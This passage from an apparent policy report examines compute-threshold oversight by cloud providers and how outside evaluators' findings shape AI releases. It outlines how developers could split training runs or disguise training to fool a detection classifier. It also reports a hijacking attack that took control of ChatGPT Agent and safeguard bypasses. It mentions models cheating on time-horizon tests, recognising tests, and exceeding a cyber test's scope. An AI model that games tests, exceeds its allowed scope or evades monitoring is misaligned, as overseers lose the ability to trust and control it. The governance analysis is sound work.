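1. Chip time: 10,000 chips × 720 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour = 2.59 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds.
2. Most computation possible: 2.59 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per chip-second = 2.56 × 10²⁵ operations.
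3. Likely computation: 2.56 × 10²⁵ operations × 0.40 = 1.03 × 10²⁵ operations.

This run just exceeds the threshold. At 34% utilisation it would fall below it, at 8.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The customer might also have used 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak speed. The bill alone isn't enough to settle such a close case, but it shows that the customer could have crossed the threshold, which is reason enough to ask.

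Heim and colleagues estimated that reaching the old American threshold of 10²⁶ would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. That seems too high, because about 38,000 would be enough at the same utilisation and the peak speed used above. More customers could therefore have reached the threshold than the paper implies.

### Where the inference fails

A developer can split a training run across providers, most simply by training the model on one provider's chips for ten days and then moving the partly trained model to another provider. If the developer in the example used three providers in turn, each would see about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold.

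*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) argues that regulators could probably catch a developer splitting a job among providers to stay below a compute threshold. It assumes that fewer than ten providers can handle such work, and that these providers identify their customers and report large jobs to one another or to a central body. The technology for this mostly exists, but the reporting arrangement is mostly not in place. Heim and colleagues add that each new generation of models needs about ten times more compute than the last, so a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below a threshold set just above current models. This is true if the developer plans to train a model far above the threshold, but a model slightly above it would require only two providers.

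Providers would therefore have to report jobs well below the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Egan and Heim's version, in which each provider adds up a customer's chip-hours and raises a warning at set fractions of the limit. Many of these warnings would concern honest customers. The largest training runs need well over 100 megawatts of power, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), and few sites can supply that much, so a developer may have to use several sites for reasons unrelated to regulation.

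Providers may also mistake training for serving users, or the reverse. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether nine routine readings from a chip, including its power use, temperature and memory use, could tell the two apart. Training takes about three times as much computation as serving for each piece of text, because it also involves calculating how to adjust the model. Over 1,404 runs, the paper's classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

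That is impressive, but it also wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training. If the same rate applied to whole jobs, a provider that screened 1,000 jobs, ten of them undeclared training, would catch about ten and wrongly flag about 30, so about three in four flags would be mistakes. Providers should therefore respond to a flag by asking the customer about the job rather than shutting it down.

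Rahman and Tajdari also tried to fool their own classifier. It almost always caught disguised training that used several chips at once. But when they used a copy of the classifier to design the disguise, it missed up to 94% of the training. After they retrained it on similar tricks, it caught 43% to 87% of the ones it had not seen. Their largest machines had eight chips, far fewer than a leading developer uses. Their main categories of training do not include reinforcement learning, which may look like serving users because the model spends much of its time producing answers.

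A developer that owns its data centres has no separate compute provider to check it. Google trains Gemini on its own chips, and Anthropic's plan to lease chips directly would reduce the role of cloud companies there too. A cloud provider can usually trust the readings from its own machines, but a developer that controls the machines could forge them unless the chips resist tampering. For such cases, Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could at least learn where to inspect by requiring owners to register large data centres.

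Finally, a model can be very capable without reaching the threshold. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion of its parameters (adjustable numbers) active for each one. At the usual six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. V3 still competed with the leading models of its time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends a mechanism for updating any threshold. A lower threshold would cover more such models, but also many customers who pose little risk.

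Anyone can download V3 and run it outside the large clouds. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes from developments like this that checks by compute providers are necessary but insufficient. The checks are also more intrusive when a provider monitors how people use a finished model than when it monitors how a company trains one, because individual queries can reveal private matters.

### A checker with its own interests

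Banks rarely compete with the customers they check, but the big cloud companies sell their own AI models and partly own some developers. A provider might therefore accept a weak explanation from a developer it partly owns but reject the same explanation from a rival.

Heim and colleagues worry mostly that providers will be too lenient. A developer and a provider with close financial ties both gain from fast progress, which gives them unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They propose extra outside scrutiny, licences for providers and perhaps limits on such partnerships. A provider's harshness towards a rival deserves as much attention, because the provider could present it as caution. If chips cost $2 an hour, a ten-day pause would waste $4.8 million for the customer in the example, and a competitor might launch first.

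Penalties can also make a checker too cautious. US banks risk large fines for failing to report a suspicious payment and very little for reporting an innocent one. They and other US financial businesses filed about 4.6 million reports in 2023. A cloud company in the same position might report everyone or turn away customers from whole countries.

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What it leaves open |
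|---|---|---|
| Reports go only to a regulator | The provider's sales staff and model developers using the information | Reports that leave out a favoured customer |
| A narrow legal duty | Searches through customers' data, and punishment on vague grounds | Evasion that the law did not foresee |
| Outside inspection of the provider | Favouring a partner or harming a rival | Cases outside the inspectors' sample |
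| Appeal before service is cut | Shutdowns based on a mistake | Harm while the appeal is under way |

A narrow duty to report every customer above a fixed number of chip-hours does the most to reduce the conflict, because it leaves the provider no discretion to abuse. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators inspect providers' customer records, usage logs and system settings. The narrow duty also makes inspection easier, because inspectors could compare the reports with customers' bills, which a provider can't easily shrink without losing money.

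The regulator, not the provider, should then decide whether to stop a customer. For most training runs, it is reasonable to allow an appeal before the shutdown, since a model in training seldom causes immediate harm. In an emergency the appeal can come afterwards, as under the cut-off clause suggested for supply contracts. Copying the banking rules too closely would interfere with appeals, because US banks may not tell customers that they have reported them, and customers need to know about an accusation to appeal against it.

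*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites a separate objection, that customer checks by cloud companies conflict with privacy rules. Heim and colleagues reply that their plan covers a few large companies, and that laws such as the EU's GDPR mainly protect individuals. This reply works for training runs, but much less well for monitoring what millions of people ask a model.

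### American rules

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained. Companies would also have had to certify compliance each year, according to Asia Financial's *US Plans New Rules for Cloud Firms*. NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that reporting foreign customers' training runs could deter international collaboration. The plan was still a proposal in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. In June 2026 the think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that cloud providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers or share that information with the government.

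Two broader plans for controlling chip exports also failed. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences worldwide, but the Trump administration never enforced it. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports worldwide.

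Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could rent them in countries such as Malaysia. Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists three advantages that some people saw in this: the US government can see what Chinese technology companies are doing, American cloud companies keep their market share, and Washington keeps some leverage for later.

A rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that the supplier knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other restricted countries. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% utilisation, that many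 chips would take about 13 months to reach the EU's threshold, so the US rule applies to much smaller customers.

Suppliers must ask foreign data centres about their customers. If a data centre refuses to answer or can't, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a violation, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The check also covers customers who train models for a restricted company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres that already serve restricted companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

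No licence is needed if the computing power serves only a commercial recommender system, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. This exemption will be hard to police because a provider can't confirm the use from the number of chips and hours. The provider will have to rely largely on what the customer says.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not subject to its export rules, and it supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend its authority. Congress has not passed the bill, and WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule. BIS now says that existing rules have prohibited such rentals since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The public can comment on the new rule until 18 January 2027.

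Even if the rule survives, it covers only part of what Heim and colleagues proposed. Its checks depend on where a customer or its parent company has its headquarters, so an American developer could train a dangerous model in an American data centre without triggering them.

### European rules

The EU's AI Act instead requires developers, whatever their nationality, to report large training runs, and places no matching duty on cloud companies. Other EU laws require cloud companies to protect their systems and report serious security incidents, and require large data centres to report their energy use. The Commission cannot tell from either kind of report who has trained a large model.

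The Commission therefore has little to compare with a developer's figures. It could get a second figure if the EU required providers to report any customer whose chips and hours could have produced 10²⁵ operations. In the example, the provider would report a possible 2.56 × 10²⁵ operations, and the developer would have to explain why it had sent no notice. If the developer had reached only 34% utilisation, it could show that with its training logs.

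## Making findings count in decisions

Independent evaluators with good access can tell a governing body a great deal, and cloud companies can tell a regulator which customers are training large models, but the recipients can ignore these reports. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI made repairs, but its own committee decided whether they were good enough. An outsider without a vote has more influence if it and the decision-maker agree beforehand on how the decision-maker will respond to its findings, from a written reply to a ban on release.

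### From advice to a certificate

The table lists seven arrangements in order of increasing force.

| Arrangement | What a finding leads to | Who can defeat it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The governing body hears it | The governing body, by ignoring it; staff, by summarising it mildly |
| Written reply | An answer within a set time | The governing body, by answering politely and changing nothing |
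| Comply or explain | A change, or a published reason for refusing | The governing body, with a stock explanation that nobody challenges |
| Direct access | A report straight to the board or a regulator | Management, through a contract that forbids it; a board or regulator that does nothing |
| Automatic delay | A later release date | The developer, by disputing how serious the finding is or waiting out the delay |
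| Preset threshold | A particular safeguard, once a test result passes an agreed level | Whoever sets the level, revises it or chooses how to measure it |
| Certificate | No release until the certifier approves | The developer, by choosing a lenient certifier or misleading a strict one |

A duty to reply can achieve a lot. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot regulate. When it makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must by law reply in writing within 90 days. The organisations it advises have adopted more than four in five of its recommendations, but they have resisted some important ones for decades. The board first asked for automatic train control after a collision in 1969, and Congress required it only in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people.

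A contract can stop an evaluator from warning a regulator. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes sample clauses from the company's agreements with outside testers. Under these clauses, unreleased models, their output and anything a tester learns from using them are confidential, and the tester needs OpenAI's written approval to publish any of it. One clause exempts disclosures required by law or a court, but a tester who volunteered a warning to a regulator could still breach the contract unless a whistleblower law protected the tester. Contracts should always allow evaluators to report what they find to the developer's board and at least one named public authority. OpenAI could still bar testers from passing secrets to its competitors.

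A developer that sets a threshold in advance commits to a safeguard before knowing how much it will cost. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the institute's first year, sets the goal of deciding in advance which test results would count as crossing each threshold. The outcome can still depend on the choice of measurement. For example, METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied widely depending on how cheating was counted, so a 50-hour threshold would have triggered a safeguard under one counting method but not another.

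UK AISI also thought the science was too young for evaluators to certify that a model is safe. The science has advanced since then, but models have also become better at recognising tests. Certificates can fail even in a mature industry. The US aviation regulator gave Boeing the certificate it needed for its 737 MAX aircraft. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the regulator about flight-control software that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people.

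### A warning ten days before release

A hypothetical case shows how much the arrangement matters. An evaluator tests a new model without its safeguards and finds that it can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a toxin. The model succeeds in 12 of 40 attempts, compared with 1 of 40 for its predecessor. The evaluator also finds a way past the safeguards on the customer version. It reports both findings ten days before the planned release.

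Evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release, Dave Kasten of the research group Palisade Research told NPR. This leaves little time for a follow-up. Under UK AISI's early plan, the most thorough tests, meant for large jumps in capability, could take several weeks.

An evaluator that can only give advice might send the developer's safety team a memo on how it got around the model's safeguards. Engineers block that method and rerun their own tests. The release committee reads a one-paragraph summary, and the model comes out on schedule. The system card thanks outside testers for helping to improve the safeguards, but nobody outside the developer knows whether a slightly different method would work.

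**Comply or explain.** The evaluator recommends that the company let it retest the repaired model before release. The committee must wait for the retest or publish its reasons for refusing. The engineers finish the repair four days before the release date, too late for a retest, and the committee decides to go ahead. Its chair signs a public statement that the company's own tests found the repair effective and that the evaluator will check it within three weeks. The model comes out on schedule, but customers know that no outsider has checked the repair. Having signed the statement, the chair also has a personal reason to make sure the internal tests were good.

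**Automatic delay.** Under the contract, a finding this serious postpones the release for 20 working days or until the evaluator confirms the repair, whichever is sooner. The evaluator bypasses the first repair in the second week and confirms a second one on the last day. The model comes out 18 days late, with safeguards that an outsider has checked.

If the developer would have earned $20 million a day from the model, the delay costs it up to $360 million. A false alarm could cost it just as much. The developer has a strong reason to dispute the finding, to hire an evaluator that rarely finds anything, or to postpone outside testing until after release. Both sides should agree on what counts as serious before testing begins, and someone other than the developer should choose the evaluator.

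The rule also gives the developer a good reason to let evaluators start sooner. If the warning had arrived four weeks before the planned release date, the same 20 working days would not have delayed the release.

### What outside findings have changed

The best-documented results of evaluators' findings are repairs. In July 2025 CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker, then combined them with a hijacking attack, which feeds hostile instructions to the agent. The combined attack, which worked about half the time, let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business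 day.

OpenAI says CAISI overturned its own first impression, while CyberScoop says CAISI overturned that of OpenAI's engineers, and it is unclear which is right. Either way, the working attack was hard information in Aghion and Tirole's sense, because OpenAI could check it. CAISI had early access to the product but attacked it after release, so the launch did not depend on the result.

AISI worked with OpenAI from May to August 2025 on safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. AISI could use model versions that refused fewer requests, read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models and switch off some protections to test others separately. The two teams met about once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded to some of them by changing its products, enforcement or classifier training. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated methods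 to get past the whole system, and developing them set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker.

These accounts come mostly from OpenAI, which chose the examples. NIST confirms that CAISI's work led to security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic, though NIST is CAISI's parent agency and shares the credit. The repairs are good evidence that a developer will act on a finding when it can check the fault and fix it easily, but weaker evidence of what happens when a finding threatens a launch. OpenAI deliberately kept its work with AISI separate from any single release.

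Outsiders have also changed how a developer tests its models. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as dangerous as possible. Anyone can download and retrain gpt-oss, so the company wanted to know the worst a malicious user could do. Outside reviewers examined its methods, and OpenAI changed the training process in response. It also recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, in effect a voluntary version of comply or explain.

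In a third example, from OpenAI, biology experts rated how much ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 could help a novice. OpenAI included the ratings in its assessment before each launch, but it doesn't describe any decision that changed because of them.

There is much less evidence of postponed or cancelled releases. Sam Altman postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests, but gave no sign that outside reviewers had asked for the delay. Apollo Research advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic released a later version. Anthropic also made its own decision to keep its Mythos model from the general public because of the model's hacking ability, a case that an Illinois legislator cited in WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

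There is no public record of an outside evaluator's finding stopping a release. Findings may have delayed some releases, since a company that postpones a launch by two weeks after a private warning has little reason to announce it. A government may be able to stop a release with its legal powers, but it would be using a decision right that evaluators lack.

### The law on outside evaluation

Most current and proposed rules leave the choice of evaluator to the developer.

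| Rule | Who chooses the evaluator | What the developer must disclose | What follows an adverse finding | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer | Evaluators' reports to the Commission, within confidentiality limits; a public summary where needed | The developer must judge whether the risk is acceptable; the Commission can intervene | In force for companies that signed |
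| California's SB 53 | The developer, if it uses one | How far outsiders took part in its risk assessments | Nothing specific | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | Its safety framework and serious incidents | None reported | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | A redacted audit report to the public; a report to the state | The state can seek penalties if the developer broke the law | Audits begin in 2028 |
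| FRONTIER Act | The developer; the largest must use a licensed verifier | Redacted reports to the public; the verifier's full assessments go to the government | A written reply, or an emergency order if disaster is imminent | Bill in Congress |
| White House accord | Not specified | Nothing to the public | A board committee ensures that the company fixes the problem | Voluntary |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but they can do so themselves, so NPR described outside evaluation as recommended, not required. Companies that sign the code of practice also commit to using qualified independent evaluators, unless they can show that a model is as safe as one already assessed, or they searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception is a loophole because the field is so small, though a company that uses it must allow for the extra uncertainty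 when it judges the risk.

The code's standard of "appropriate" access is vague. It can mean current best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and Charnock and colleagues match these three meanings to their three access levels. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also appoint its own experts to evaluate a model, so it does not have to rely on the developer's choice.

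California's SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report certain incidents, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* explains. It doesn't require them to hire an evaluator. Two more laws, from September 2026, regulate auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) reports that anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register from 2029, though the governor has ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year. Anyone who was responsible for what is being audited must wait 12 months before auditing it. Developers still don't need an audit to do business in California, but having one can reduce their legal liability.

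New York requires one independent audit, when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply, WTOP News reports. Illinois was the first state to require one every year, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). TechNet, a trade group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework, which is a much narrower question than whether its models are safe, so the objection is not a strong one. The law's greater weakness is that a developer with an undemanding framework can pass easily.

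### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a bill that addresses this weakness, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their frameworks. They could pay the auditor, but the amount could not depend on its findings. The largest developers would also need a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards were good enough.

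The verifier would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer could not ask for milder wording before officials saw the report. The next steps would be:

1. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier in writing what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections.
2. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
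3. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

A verifier that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

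These two procedures leave a large gap between them. A developer that answered on time but made an inadequate repair would face no separate penalty for it unless a catastrophe became imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have tools for closing such gaps earlier. Fathom is right, because an imminent danger may leave no time for a repair.

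The bill would also give verifiers a reason to report problems. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had assessed turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction. A verifier that stayed silent would therefore risk more than the one in the invented example of the $5 million client. But a cautious verifier might protect itself by recommending every correction it could think of, and developers might stop taking its recommendations seriously.

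The *FRONTIER Act*, which LegiScan (2026) lists as pending in committee, would stop states from imposing their own audit duties on frontier developers. Its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

### The White House accord

Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the accord on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four parts: internal controls on models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The committee receives the auditor's reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems. This would give outsiders direct access to the board, which is a gain if the committee members are independent of management.

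The accord has no penalties, and it doesn't settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. In December the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" for the board committee to meet by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the first deadline by signing a contract, and its board committee could meet before the auditor had found anything.

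The government's own review of models before release is even harder to judge. Fortune (2026) reported in August that participation was voluntary and that the White House had no plans to publish the rules. The public can't tell what a developer has to do if the review finds a danger.

### Should an evaluator have a vote?

Supporters of a vote can point out that a company can easily consult an evaluator and then change nothing. An evaluator with a vote could record its dissent, which would give the company a reason to settle problems before the vote.

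A single vote seldom changes the outcome. Suppose an evaluator has one of nine seats on a release committee that decides by simple majority. Its vote changes the result only when the other eight members split four to four. If each of them independently favours release 80% of the time, that happens in fewer than 5% of decisions. Otherwise the evaluator's vote makes no difference, but the developer can still tell the public that the evaluator took part.

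A veto would have far more force, but it would also make the objections more serious. An evaluator might have to judge its own earlier approvals and also an incident it helped to cause. On 3 August 2026, AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had exceeded the scope of a cyber test AISI was running. If AISI had held a veto over those models, it would have had an interest in blaming them instead of its own test.

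Politicians and companies would also fight much harder over who got the evaluator's job if an evaluator could block a product worth billions of dollars. Eastland writes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump administration officials distrusted many of the best-qualified evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, who had been the president's chief adviser on AI, dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

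A veto would also blur responsibility. After an accident, the developer could say that the evaluator had approved the release, and the evaluator could reply that the developer had built the model and supplied the evidence. The FRONTIER Act keeps the roles separate by letting the developer decide, the verifier give an opinion and the Secretary of Commerce intervene. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. This protection is reasonable when a verifier only gives an opinion, but it would be much harder to defend if the verifier could have stopped the release.

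A temporary power to delay would keep much of the benefit. Britain's House of Lords can delay most laws for about a year but can't block them permanently. An evaluator could postpone a release for up to 20 working days if it had evidence that someone else could reproduce. The board would then decide and publish its reasons, unless the law gave the decision to a regulator. Tests can show that a model is dangerous much more convincingly than they can show that it is safe, so the science can more easily support a delay than a safety certificate.

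### Should a compute provider have a vote?

A compute provider has some claim to a say. Its data centres may hold the model's weights, its own systems are at risk if a model escapes control, and it could lose a very large customer in a disaster. It may also know things that the developer's board doesn't, such as a weakness in a data centre's security.

The compute provider's commercial interest is a stronger reason to refuse it a vote. A provider that earns a share of a model's sales, as Amazon and Google do with Anthropic, loses revenue if the launch is late. If it also sells a rival model, it may gain customers from the same delay. It could therefore vote either way for reasons unrelated to safety, and other committee members would find it hard to tell whether it had. A vote would also reveal the developer's release plans to a competitor, which adds an antitrust problem.

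An evaluator needs more bargaining power because the developer can usually do without the evaluator, but a large compute provider already has plenty. A vote would add to the provider's power, and a veto would be worse because the provider could trade its approval for a better contract.

The developer should instead have to listen to the provider on matters the provider knows first-hand, and answer in writing. If the provider warns that a data centre can't protect a model's weights from theft, for example, the warning should go to the release committee and an independent evaluator. The committee could then postpone the release or move the weights. The provider could still suspend service in an emergency under the narrow clause suggested for supply contracts, but a dispute about whether the model is ready for customers would not count as an emergency.
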